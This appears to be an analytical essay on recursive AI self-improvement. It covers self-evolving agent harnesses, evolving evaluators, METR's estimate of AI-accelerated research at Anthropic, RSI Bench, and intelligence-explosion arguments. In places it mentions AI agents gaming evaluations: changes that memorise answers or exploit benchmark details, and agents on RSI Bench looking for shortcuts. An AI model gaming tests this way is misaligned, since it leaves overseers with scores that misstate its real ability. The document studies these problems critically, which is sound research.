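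*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides the design of a self-improving system into nine choices, including how widely the system is meant to reuse what it learns, where its feedback comes from, and what a change must achieve to be kept. The general goal in *RSI-Env* affected only the intended reuse, and neither the feedback nor the rule for keeping changes supported that goal.

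### Hidden and varied tasks

The simplest way to support a claim of general improvement is to test changes on tasks that the improver cannot see. A change that memorises answers then gains nothing, which is why AIDE² hid its grades from the research agent. But hidden tasks can expose a narrow change without helping the system find a general one. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench into 45 for practice, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The chosen harnesses showed no significant gain on the final test. Ten tasks are very few for choosing a version, since each is worth ten percentage points. *DarwinX* (2026) reports a small gain from a similar design. Its evolved harness solved three more of 41 held-out tasks with each of two language models.

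Rules about which changes to propose and accept can also push a system toward gains that carry over. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, let a system improve its harness on a set of legal tasks and then tested it on three benchmarks of other professional work. Their method allows fewer edits per proposal as the run goes on, which makes it clearer which edit caused a gain. The language model that proposes the edits also reviews them in a separate role, and rejects any that contain task names, answers or other benchmark details. The system accepts a change that makes the agent more expensive only if it raises the score enough to justify the cost, and it removes parts of the harness that have stopped helping.

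| Version | Legal tasks used for selection | Average on three unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 39.7 |
| Search without these rules | 92.8 | 40.3 |
| Rules for acceptance only | 90.7 | 41.9 |
| Rules for proposals only | 91.5 | 41.0 |
| All the rules | 90.5 | 43.6 |

The unrestricted search produced the best score on the legal tasks and almost no gain elsewhere. With all the rules applied, the gain on the legal tasks was only a third as large, but the gain on the unseen benchmarks was more than six times as large. A developer who looked only at the selection score would have picked the version that improved less on unseen benchmarks. The rules can't catch everything, though. A check for benchmark-specific details would probably miss Hyperagents' preference for simple models, because it names no task and contains no answers.

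Developers can also vary the practice tasks. When Xu, Yang and colleagues gave Hyperagents a different card battle to practise on each time, it scored 1.433 on new battles, compared with 0.772 when it practised on the same one repeatedly. But on the quest game, repeating one task gave a slightly higher score on new tasks of the same difficulty.

Qiankai Xu went further in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), mixing 60 new tasks from five benchmarks in each round of practice. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness gained about 5 points on held-out tasks from those benchmarks and 12.5 points on five other benchmarks. Nearly all of the second gain came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 34 to 90. The original harness had often crashed there because it passed the model more text than the model could accept, and the new one cut long outputs short.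 The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

That repair helps with almost any task, so a large gain on one benchmark can come from a general change. How much such a change helps depends on how often the old system ran into the problem.

Practising on varied tasks protects only the skills those tasks cover. In a later stage, the same system practised on a new benchmark and on 20 old tasks meant to preserve its earlier skills. Its score on GAIA2, an old benchmark, still fell from 47 to 38. A new rule had made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible to complete, and none of the 20 old tasks belonged to that category. Adding more old tasks would make such gaps rarer but could not rule them out.

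A varied set of tasks also makes the improver's job harder, because it has to work out which failures have a common cause. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna kept shortening the record of its own work, which removed information it needed and made its runs longer. It attributed the longer runs to repeated useless attempts and shortened the record further. Its average score fell by 9 points.

### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

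A fixed test gives less and less guidance as agents improve, because eventually they all do well on it. For tasks such as writing a paper, there may be no automatic test to begin with. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, address both problems by improving the evaluators along with the agents. (The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep evolving because their competitors do.)

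The search works in stages:

1. A frozen evaluator scores every agent during a stage, so all the scores are comparable.
2. Meanwhile, the system breeds rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the stage, a rival takes over if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher than that of the current evaluator.
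4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, and rates agents again as it returns to them.

Let $Q$ be an evaluator's true accuracy on the known examples. If each measured accuracy is within $\eta$ of the true one, and the system picks the evaluator with the highest measured accuracy, then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

With measurements accurate to within 2 percentage points, a replacement can be at most 4 points worse than the evaluator it replaces. The stages get longer as the search goes on so that fewer evaluations have to be repeated. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, a search with 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 repeats, compared with about 500,000 if it repeated all earlier evaluations after every new one.

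When the evaluator changes over time, an agent can't rely indefinitely on habits that scored well with one evaluator. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the system added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests. Its best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a version of Hyperagents that used the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and a fixed evaluator. The held-out tasks came from the same benchmark, so the result shows better programming rather than transfer to a new kind of work.

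The clearest test of transfer used the robot task from the original Hyperagents experiments, in which agents write reward functions for a four-legged robot. In this test, the task changed between stages instead of the evaluator. After a stage of ordinary walking, the system put increasingly large obstacles in the robot's path. The agents then had to write rewards for jumping, which had not been part of the search. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them. The average score was 0.365 with obstacles and 0.306 without. However, five searches is a small sample, and getting over an obstacle is already partway to jumping. People also chose the obstacles, so they partly directed the search.

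Evolving evaluators can share the agents' faults. The best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successor for rejecting them. The new reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers in the test set and 29% to 31% of the AI papers. But half of the papers in that set deserved acceptance, so the rates were similar partly because the reviewer rejected too many papers from both groups.

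The writers that evolved with these reviewers had about 40% of their papers accepted by a panel of AI reviewers, compared with 22% for writers from the fixed-evaluator search. One panel reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are included. In mathematics, the best evolved agent had a higher average score than a human-designed proof-writing system, but produced fewer completely correct proofs (48% compared with 55%).

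The fixed examples also limit how general this method can make agents. In a plain-language account of the project, Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that checking evaluators against the examples' known answers restricts them to what those answers can measure. They suggest adding other objectives and keeping the known answers mainly as a safeguard. A reviewer that gets better at predicting conference decisions will push writers towards papers that conferences accept. To push agents towards general learning, the fixed examples would have to show which agents had learned unfamiliar tasks quickly.

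### Letting the system invent its own tasks

Developers can also stop relying on a fixed supply of tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe open-endedness as the ability to keep inventing new, interesting and increasingly complex things without a fixed objective. Most systems of this kind have a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that learns from them.

The proposer typically aims for tasks that the solver can sometimes do, because a solver learns little from tasks it always or never completes. *SENTINEL* (2026) therefore writes harder versions of tasks that an agent has mastered. When an agent never solves a task, it writes an easier one around the step where the agent fails. *ClawLoop* (2026) keeps the required skill the same and changes the subject, so that an agent can't succeed by recognising the setting. Both approaches change the tasks, so a narrow trick that would keep working on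 a fixed test stops working.

However, harder tasks aren't always better practice. In the card game from *SelfImprove-Bench*, Hyperagents scored 1.314 on hard battles after practising on random battles of medium difficulty, but only 1.080 after practising on battles of increasing difficulty.

A more serious problem is that the proposer may stop producing new kinds of problem. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that this happened early in training, around the time the solver stopped improving. Standard measures of variety did not detect it because they compare wording. A question about filling a bath and one about painting a fence share hardly any words but can require the same calculation. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this apparent variety a "Diversity Illusion". A proposer can also vary its questions within each round but repeat the same sets across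 rounds. The solver then practises the same skills on more and more tasks, and its practice scores do not reveal the problem.

The system also needs a way to check whether an answer is right. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes how several systems do this. Agent0 treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so if six attempts out of ten make the same mistake, the solver trains on that mistake even if the other four are right. SPICE takes questions and answers from documents, which brings in outside knowledge but depends on the choice of documents. Absolute Zero runs code to check its answers, which is more reliable but limits practice to problems that a program can express.

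*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) explains why going beyond such problems is difficult. Without a reliable check, the solver's success rate can't be measured reliably, so the proposer can't set the right difficulty and may alternate between trivial and impossible tasks. It also tends to write the clean, familiar tasks that were common in its training data and to neglect rare ones, such as subtle metaphors and unusual logical paradoxes. A system that invents its own curriculum may therefore practise least on the tasks most unfamiliar to it.

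## What is AI-assisted research improving at the leading laboratories?

AI-assisted research is improving models' performance on well-specified tasks, and at Anthropic it may have roughly doubled the pace of improvement. The evidence that it improves general learning ability is weaker. Most of that evidence is benchmark scores, which rise when a model learns better but also when its developers train it on similar tasks. At the leading laboratories, people and AI systems improve the models together, and they can change the weights and training process, which Hyperagents and AIDE² did not change.

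### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the study's methods. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. The data included scores for unreleased models, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the models.

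METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
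| Index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, as estimated, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025.

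Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help show whether Anthropic had found better ways for models to learn or was mainly getting more out of its existing methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

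Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the same document.

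### What a capability index measures

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the index on which Anthropic based AECI. An index of this kind treats each model $m$ as having a single capability, $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ as having a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $a_b$, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

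A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 140 and 160.

| Capability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 12% |
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
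| 160 | 88% | 50% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% |

The first ten points of capability add 23 percentage points on the easier benchmark, but the last ten add only 7. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores become less useful for telling which model is stronger, and the index has to rely on harder benchmarks. METR notes that the benchmarks Anthropic uses are increasingly saturated, so the recent part of the trend is based on the fewest informative tests.

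A single number describes a model's ability fairly well because a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming and science too. General learning ability could explain this pattern, but so could several other things. A larger model trained on more data may know more about every subject. A better harness may keep a model from running out of memory during long tasks. Or developers may have trained the model in each subject separately because customers care about those subjects and benchmarks test them.

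One developer might discover a training method that needs half as many examples to learn anything, while another keeps its old method and builds practice tasks for every popular benchmark. Both models could gain ten points on the index. If the second developer had covered only some of the benchmarks, its model would score higher on those than its overall capability predicts and lower on the rest, which would be a warning sign. Covering all of them would remove that pattern. Only a test of how well the models learn an unfamiliar kind of task would tell them apart.

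METR's own results raise this problem. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes all developers, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### Did a training method cause the acceleration?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist explains the recent speed-up in AI progress without assuming that AI is helping with the research. On Epoch's public index, frontier progress became roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. These are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning its way to a correct answer. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist finds that only OpenAI's progress sped up at that point. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor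 about a year later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first speed-up, so perhaps the second happened because Anthropic adopted the same training method later.

The public data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges. METR has also seen evidence that outsiders cannot assess, but its view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025 is consistent with at least part of this account. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a middle position, attributing some of the recent speed-up to progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, rather than to more research effort.

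Others have asked whether the pace changed at all or whether there was only a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did much better than the models before it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model, suggests that Mythos may have used more training compute than the trend predicts, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. It also suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, inflating its scores. Mowshowitz answers that a single jump fits only the public models, and that the internal models METR added raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the points and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits them well.

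I find a jump combined with a moderate acceleration quite plausible, and it is within METR's range. But the cause matters more than the exact size for the question of general learning. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers should help most on benchmarks made of such problems, which are the tasks METR's estimate covers.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to how much help researchers must be getting. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.) Capability depends on training compute and on "compute multipliers", improvements in method that have the same effect as more compute. Let $c$ be the yearly growth from compute and $a$ the yearly growth from better methods. If total growth doubles while $c$ stays the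 same, growth from better methods has to become

$$2(c + a) - c = c + 2a$$

which is $2 + c/a$ times its old value. When compute and methods used to contribute equally, that is 3 times. When methods contributed twice as much as compute, it is 2.5 times. These match Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because METR's estimates are uncertain.

Finding better methods also requires labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows as before, tripling research output takes nine times the labour, since $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times this way, and about 10 times after accounting for each improvement being harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

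Other evidence gives lower or vaguer figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions and with code of equal quality, eight times as much code implies a researcher's output more than doubled. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Staff reports also deserve caution. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May, it found that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

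A compute multiplier means that a model gets more out of each unit of training, but not necessarily that it has become better at learning in general. Developers measure multipliers by the capability a model reaches, so a method that only helps with mathematics and programming would still count as a large multiplier if those subjects dominated the tests.

Faster training code also helps, and AI is very good at speeding it up. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Like other gains in speed, this doesn't make a model learn more from each example.

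### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The finding accompanied a new model that scored above the index's trend. DeepMind attributed the higher score to more compute and investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) assesses the model's safety.

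In an interview published on 29 November, however, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely to mean AI helping to build its successors, rather than a system that gets better at improving itself. This claim and the steady index can both be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without help, and AI may be contributing a lot just to keep it steady. But an interview is weaker evidence than an index, and the index shows no sign of acceleration.

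OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

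OpenAI sorted this agent work into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents wrote research code, monitored training runs and gave technical help. High-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding help sessions. Agents needed supervision on longer jobs. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

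METR found roughly the same at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers told METR that there were "signs of life". So far, people choose the ideas and agents make them much easier to test, which helps as much in finding narrow improvements as general ones.

### RSI Bench

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks that Scale AI's research group used to test how well agents do research without human guidance. About 60 AI researchers contributed the tasks, which range from choosing training data and designing model architectures to making finished models run faster. An agent receives code, data, a working baseline and up to 12 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. It can test its ideas on validation data any number of times, and then submits one method for a hidden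 test. As in *SelfImprove-Bench*, its score is the share of the gap that it closes, here measured from the baseline to the best theoretically possible score, such as 100% accuracy. On one task the baseline solves 11% of the problems, so an agent that reaches 74% closes 63 of the 89 remaining points and scores 71.

Thirteen frontier models made three attempts at each task. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, while Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, no model closed more than 6.2% of the gap on average.

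Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Agents made real progress on infrastructure and on post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. When agents failed, it was often because of poor judgement, such as stopping early, testing the wrong ideas or looking for shortcuts. This fits OpenAI's finding that people still do nearly all the planning.

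The 6.2% may make agents look worse at pre-training than they are. Pre-training tasks usually measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Yi and Gosai give zero loss as an example of a best possible score, but no model can reach it on ordinary text, because some words can't be predicted. Suppose an agent lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.8, and the lowest achievable loss is 1.7. It scores only 6.7%, although it has closed 15% of the achievable gap. If the avoidable part of the loss shrinks with the 0.15th power of compute, getting the same improvement from compute alone would take about three times as much. Twelve hours on one chip is also very little for pre-training, and a method that works at that scale may fail at a larger one.

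The scores are also rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra closed 24.9% of the gap, and its successor, which OpenAI released within about a month, closed nearly five percentage points more.

### New data or a new way of learning?

An agent that trains another model can raise a score on RSI Bench by changing the data, the settings or the learning algorithm, which is the rule for updating the weights. It might collect better worked solutions for the training data. The settings include the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the number of passes through the data.

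Suppose one agent takes a model from 11% to 74% by adding 5,000 solved problems like those in the test. Another gets the same result from the original data with a new update rule. Both score 71, but only the update rule is likely to help a model learn something else, such as a language with few written texts. Even the update rule might not help there if it relies on a peculiarity of the original task. Researchers could find out by applying each method, unchanged, to a different model and a different subject. RSI Bench collects a reproducible recipe with every submission, which would make this test possible, but its headline score measures the result on the original task.

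Agents have good reason to try changing data and settings first. Changing a setting takes one line of code, and a poor choice usually wastes only a run. A new learning algorithm may need its own settings before it works at all, so it can look bad in its first few trials even if it is better. With 12 hours of computing, an agent whose only goal is a high hidden score will often do better by tuning what it was given. Machines can discover learning rules, as the DiscoRL project did with Disco57, but people designed that search to look only for learning rules and gave it billions of steps.

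### Training on purpose-built tasks

In reinforcement learning, models practise in task environments that developers build. Each environment has an assignment, the tools to carry it out and an automatic check that determines the reward. An environment might contain a broken program and a set of tests, or a copy of a shopping site and an order to place. With thousands of environments, developers can cover a large share of the work that benchmarks test.

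Training a model in environments that resemble benchmarks could raise many scores without improving its ability to learn. Suppose a model scores 40% on each of 20 benchmarks. Its developers build environments that resemble 16 of them, and training raises those scores to 75% while the other four stay at 40%. The average rises to 68%. To an outsider, the improvement would look very general because it would include large gains in programming, law, finance and a dozen other fields. Yet the model may still start at 40% on a new kind of task and learn it no faster than before.

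Training in these environments can also improve general ability. Environments for different fields reward some of the same habits, such as checking one's work, noticing that a plan has failed and trying another. A model that acquires those habits should do better even in fields that have no environments. The small transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained became general learners once they had enough training tasks, but nobody knows whether a few thousand environments are enough for a large model doing real work.

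A good test is work that developers did not design for training. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. A little over a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

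Such a large rise is hard to explain by memorised answers, and it is the best evidence here that improvement extends beyond tidy benchmark problems. But the index measures performance, and doesn't record how many examples an agent needed or whether it did its second project in a field better than its first. Developers have also known about the index for a year and could have built training environments for similar freelance work. The recent ARC-AGI results are closer to a test of learning, because the agent has to work out each game's rules as it plays.

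Fable 5.2 succeeds on about twice as many of the index's freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, but it leads only 27.4 to 24.9 on RSI Bench. The two scales differ, so the gaps can't be compared exactly, but they suggest that a model can become much better at finishing professional work while becoming only a little better at improving models.

Part of the progress from reinforcement learning may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* looks at how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI models usually fail at it. That length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but the post predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fifty-fold by raising the share to 50%. After that, it can at most double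 the amount again without increasing its total training compute.

### Learning from use

People usually get better at a job after doing it for a year, but a deployed language model mostly does not improve with use because its weights stay fixed. It can learn from the examples in a long conversation, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends unless the harness saves it. The experiments with ACE and Hyperagents show that saved notes can make a system better or worse at later tasks.

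Developers can train the next model on records of how people used the last one. The company as a whole, rather than the model alone, then learns lastingly from use, with people choosing which records to keep and what to reward. The public figures cannot separate the effect of this training from other causes of improvement. For example, OpenAI's agents succeeded at more of the tasks that researchers gave them in July than in January, but over those months the tools changed and the researchers had more practice with them.

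None of the laboratories' measures tests lasting learning directly. AECI compares finished models, and each of the three attempts on RSI Bench is independent of the others. A direct test would give a system a long series of jobs in a field new to it, let it keep any notes or weight changes, and compare its hundredth job with the same job done by a fresh copy. If later models improved more from the first 99 jobs than earlier models did, that would be much better evidence of improved learning than another ten-point gain on an index.

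## What would narrow or general improvement mean for the speed of takeoff?

Takeoff is fast if each improvement in AI speeds up AI research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Narrow gains could cause a fast takeoff if they are in AI research itself, though other abilities might then lag far behind. Gains in general learning would be more likely to keep the process going and would spread to other kinds of work. According to the published estimates, AI progress in 2026 was approaching but had not reached the point where it speeds up by itself.

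### Chalmers's two capacities

Good's argument assumes a machine that is better than people at everything. Chalmers (2010) argued in *The Singularity* that an intelligence explosion needs much less.

The philosopher David Chalmers first states the argument in terms of intelligence. It depends on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails if returns diminish quickly. Suppose a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation still improves on the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

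Many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, so Chalmers restates the argument in terms of two capacities instead. A system with more of the first, $G$, can create systems with proportionately more $G$. The second, $H$, is something we care about, such as the ability to do science. If people can create a system with more $G$ than they have, and $H$ rises with $G$, then both will explode unless something prevents it. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a possible $G$ and some specific reasoning ability as a possible $H$.

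The link between $G$ and $H$ can be loose, as long as a large enough increase in $G$ always produces some increase in $H$. But a loose link doesn't determine how fast $H$ grows. If each generation has 20% more $G$ than the last, $G$ grows a hundredfold in 26 generations. If $H$ gains one point each time $G$ grows tenfold, $H$ has no ceiling either, but each point takes about 13 generations.

Chalmers lists three possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion. There may be no capacity that amplifies itself for long. A capacity that does may not improve others, so that programming ability explodes while the ability to solve scientific or social problems hardly improves. Or people and AI systems may decide not to build successors, which Chalmers considers the most serious obstacle. Chalmers calls the second obstacle an open question but suspects that enough abilities would rise together to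 make an explosion interesting. One reason is that the self-amplifying capacity need not raise other abilities in the same system. An AI with no medical skill could still be good at designing medical AIs.

Thorstad (2022) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that arguments like this one rest on implausible assumptions about growth. Restating the argument in terms of $G$ and $H$ doesn't avoid this objection, because the argument still requires a $G$ whose returns persist over many generations.

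Chalmers also separates an explosion in intelligence from one in speed. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the speed explosion, which he later marked obsolete, computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers are AIs running on those computers, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into four years. Physical limits would prevent this, but the scenario shows that progress could become very fast without any system learning more from each example.

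### Compounding returns and three critics

Yudkowsky's later case concerns what happens when a system reinvests its gains. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own code. It then runs faster, but its output is the same as before, so a second pass gains nothing. An AI that improves how it finds improvements is different, because the new version may find changes the old one would have missed. In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average and grows rapidly if it causes more than one. Steady growth requires a balance that Yudkowsky thought unlikely to occur by chance. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) added evidence from human evolution, which does not seem to have taken longer and longer to produce each gain in ability.

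The economist Robin Hanson doubted that intelligence is a single thing an AI could reinvest in. He suspects that it is a summary of many abilities, which improve through many small, separate innovations. *The Betterness Explosion* (2011) parodies the opposite view by imagining a general theory of how to make things better. Whoever found it could use it to get better at finding such theories, and would soon outdo everyone at everything. Nobody expects such a theory, since "betterness" is only a word for what a good car and a good school have in common. If intelligence is similar, an AI project would depend on innovations from the rest of the world and could not leave it far behind.

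Chalmers's restatement partly answers Hanson's point, because it needs only one self-amplifying capacity and no theory of intelligence. Language models also tend to improve in many subjects together. Hanson's point still has some force, though, because this broad improvement may come from dozens of unrelated improvements made by developers. If so, the last improvement gives no reason to expect the next one to be easier.

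Chollet argues in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is tied to its situation. A human brain works well with a human body, human senses and a human upbringing, and would be of little use in an octopus's body. Much of what people can do also depends on language, books and tools outside the brain. Improving the brain alone would therefore soon run into limits set by everything around it. Chollet adds that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet its progress has been roughly linear because each discovery is harder than the last. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) presents Chollet as arguing that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns would prevent an explosion.

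Yudkowsky replied that people reached the Moon with brains adapted to life on the savannah, so an ability can be useful far from the situation that produced it. He also argued that science is a weak precedent, because scientists' brains stayed the same while their knowledge grew. These replies seem right that general learning is possible, but they are less convincing about speed, because even an excellent learner has to wait for the results of a medical trial.

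*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) accepts that AI could greatly speed up AI research, but does not accept that a single self-modifying agent would do it. Research consists of many tasks, such as preparing data, proposing designs and running tests, and a separate narrow system could do each. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". One of the services develops new services, so the whole collection can eventually cover almost any task even if no part of it is a general learner.

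Suppose 10,000 kinds of work each need their own service, and developers can build 100 services at a time. If building one takes a month, covering all the work takes over eight years. If AI cuts the time per service to a day, covering all the work takes 100 days, which would look to the rest of the world much like the arrival of a general system.

As in Drexler's picture, people, agents and automatic tests at the leading laboratories improve the models together, an arrangement that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts as recursive improvement. But most of the agents are copies of one broadly trained model rather than separate narrow systems. Transfer is probably one reason, since a broad model is often cheaper than many specialized ones when training on one task helps with others.

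### Three places a gain can go

The first possibility is that an improvement doesn't directly speed up AI research, as when a model gets better at drafting contracts. It may still do so indirectly, because the developer can spend the extra revenue on chips. But new chips and data centres take years to build, so this feedback is much slower than feedback through software changes.

The second is that gains stay within AI research. Agents get better at writing training code, designing experiments and interpreting results, but not at learning medicine or running a business. The growth model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this case. Its capability measure covers only research and is explicitly not a universal measure of intelligence.

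The third is a gain in general learning ability. It helps with AI research because research keeps producing unfamiliar problems. It also helps with contracts, medicine and business.

### A growth model with transfer

A simple equation shows how much transfer into research matters:

$$\dot{A} = k\,A^{\,1-b+ct}$$

$A$ is the level of AI software, or how much developers can get out of a fixed amount of hardware, and $\dot{A}$ is how fast it is rising. The constant $k$ sets the overall pace, $b$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $c$ is the return to research effort. Finally, $t$ (not time) is how far gains in $A$ transfer to research skill, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

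Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate, $k\,A^{ct-b}$, so growth speeds up when $ct > b$ and slows down when $ct < b$. The table uses $b = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, and assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| Transfer, $t$ | Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 12 months | 10 years |
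| 0.25 | 0.84 | 14 months | 25 years |
| 0 | 0.71 | 17 months | 75 years |

With full transfer, the equation implies an infinite level of software after about 3.4 years, so it must stop applying before then. With no transfer, progress slows because the model holds human effort and hardware fixed, whereas developers keep adding both. If they doubled their research effort every two years, software would eventually double every year even with $t$ at 0.

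In this model, speed depends on how much the gains transfer into research, whether or not they are general. A system that is excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else could have a $t$ close to 1, so the second case can be enough for acceleration.

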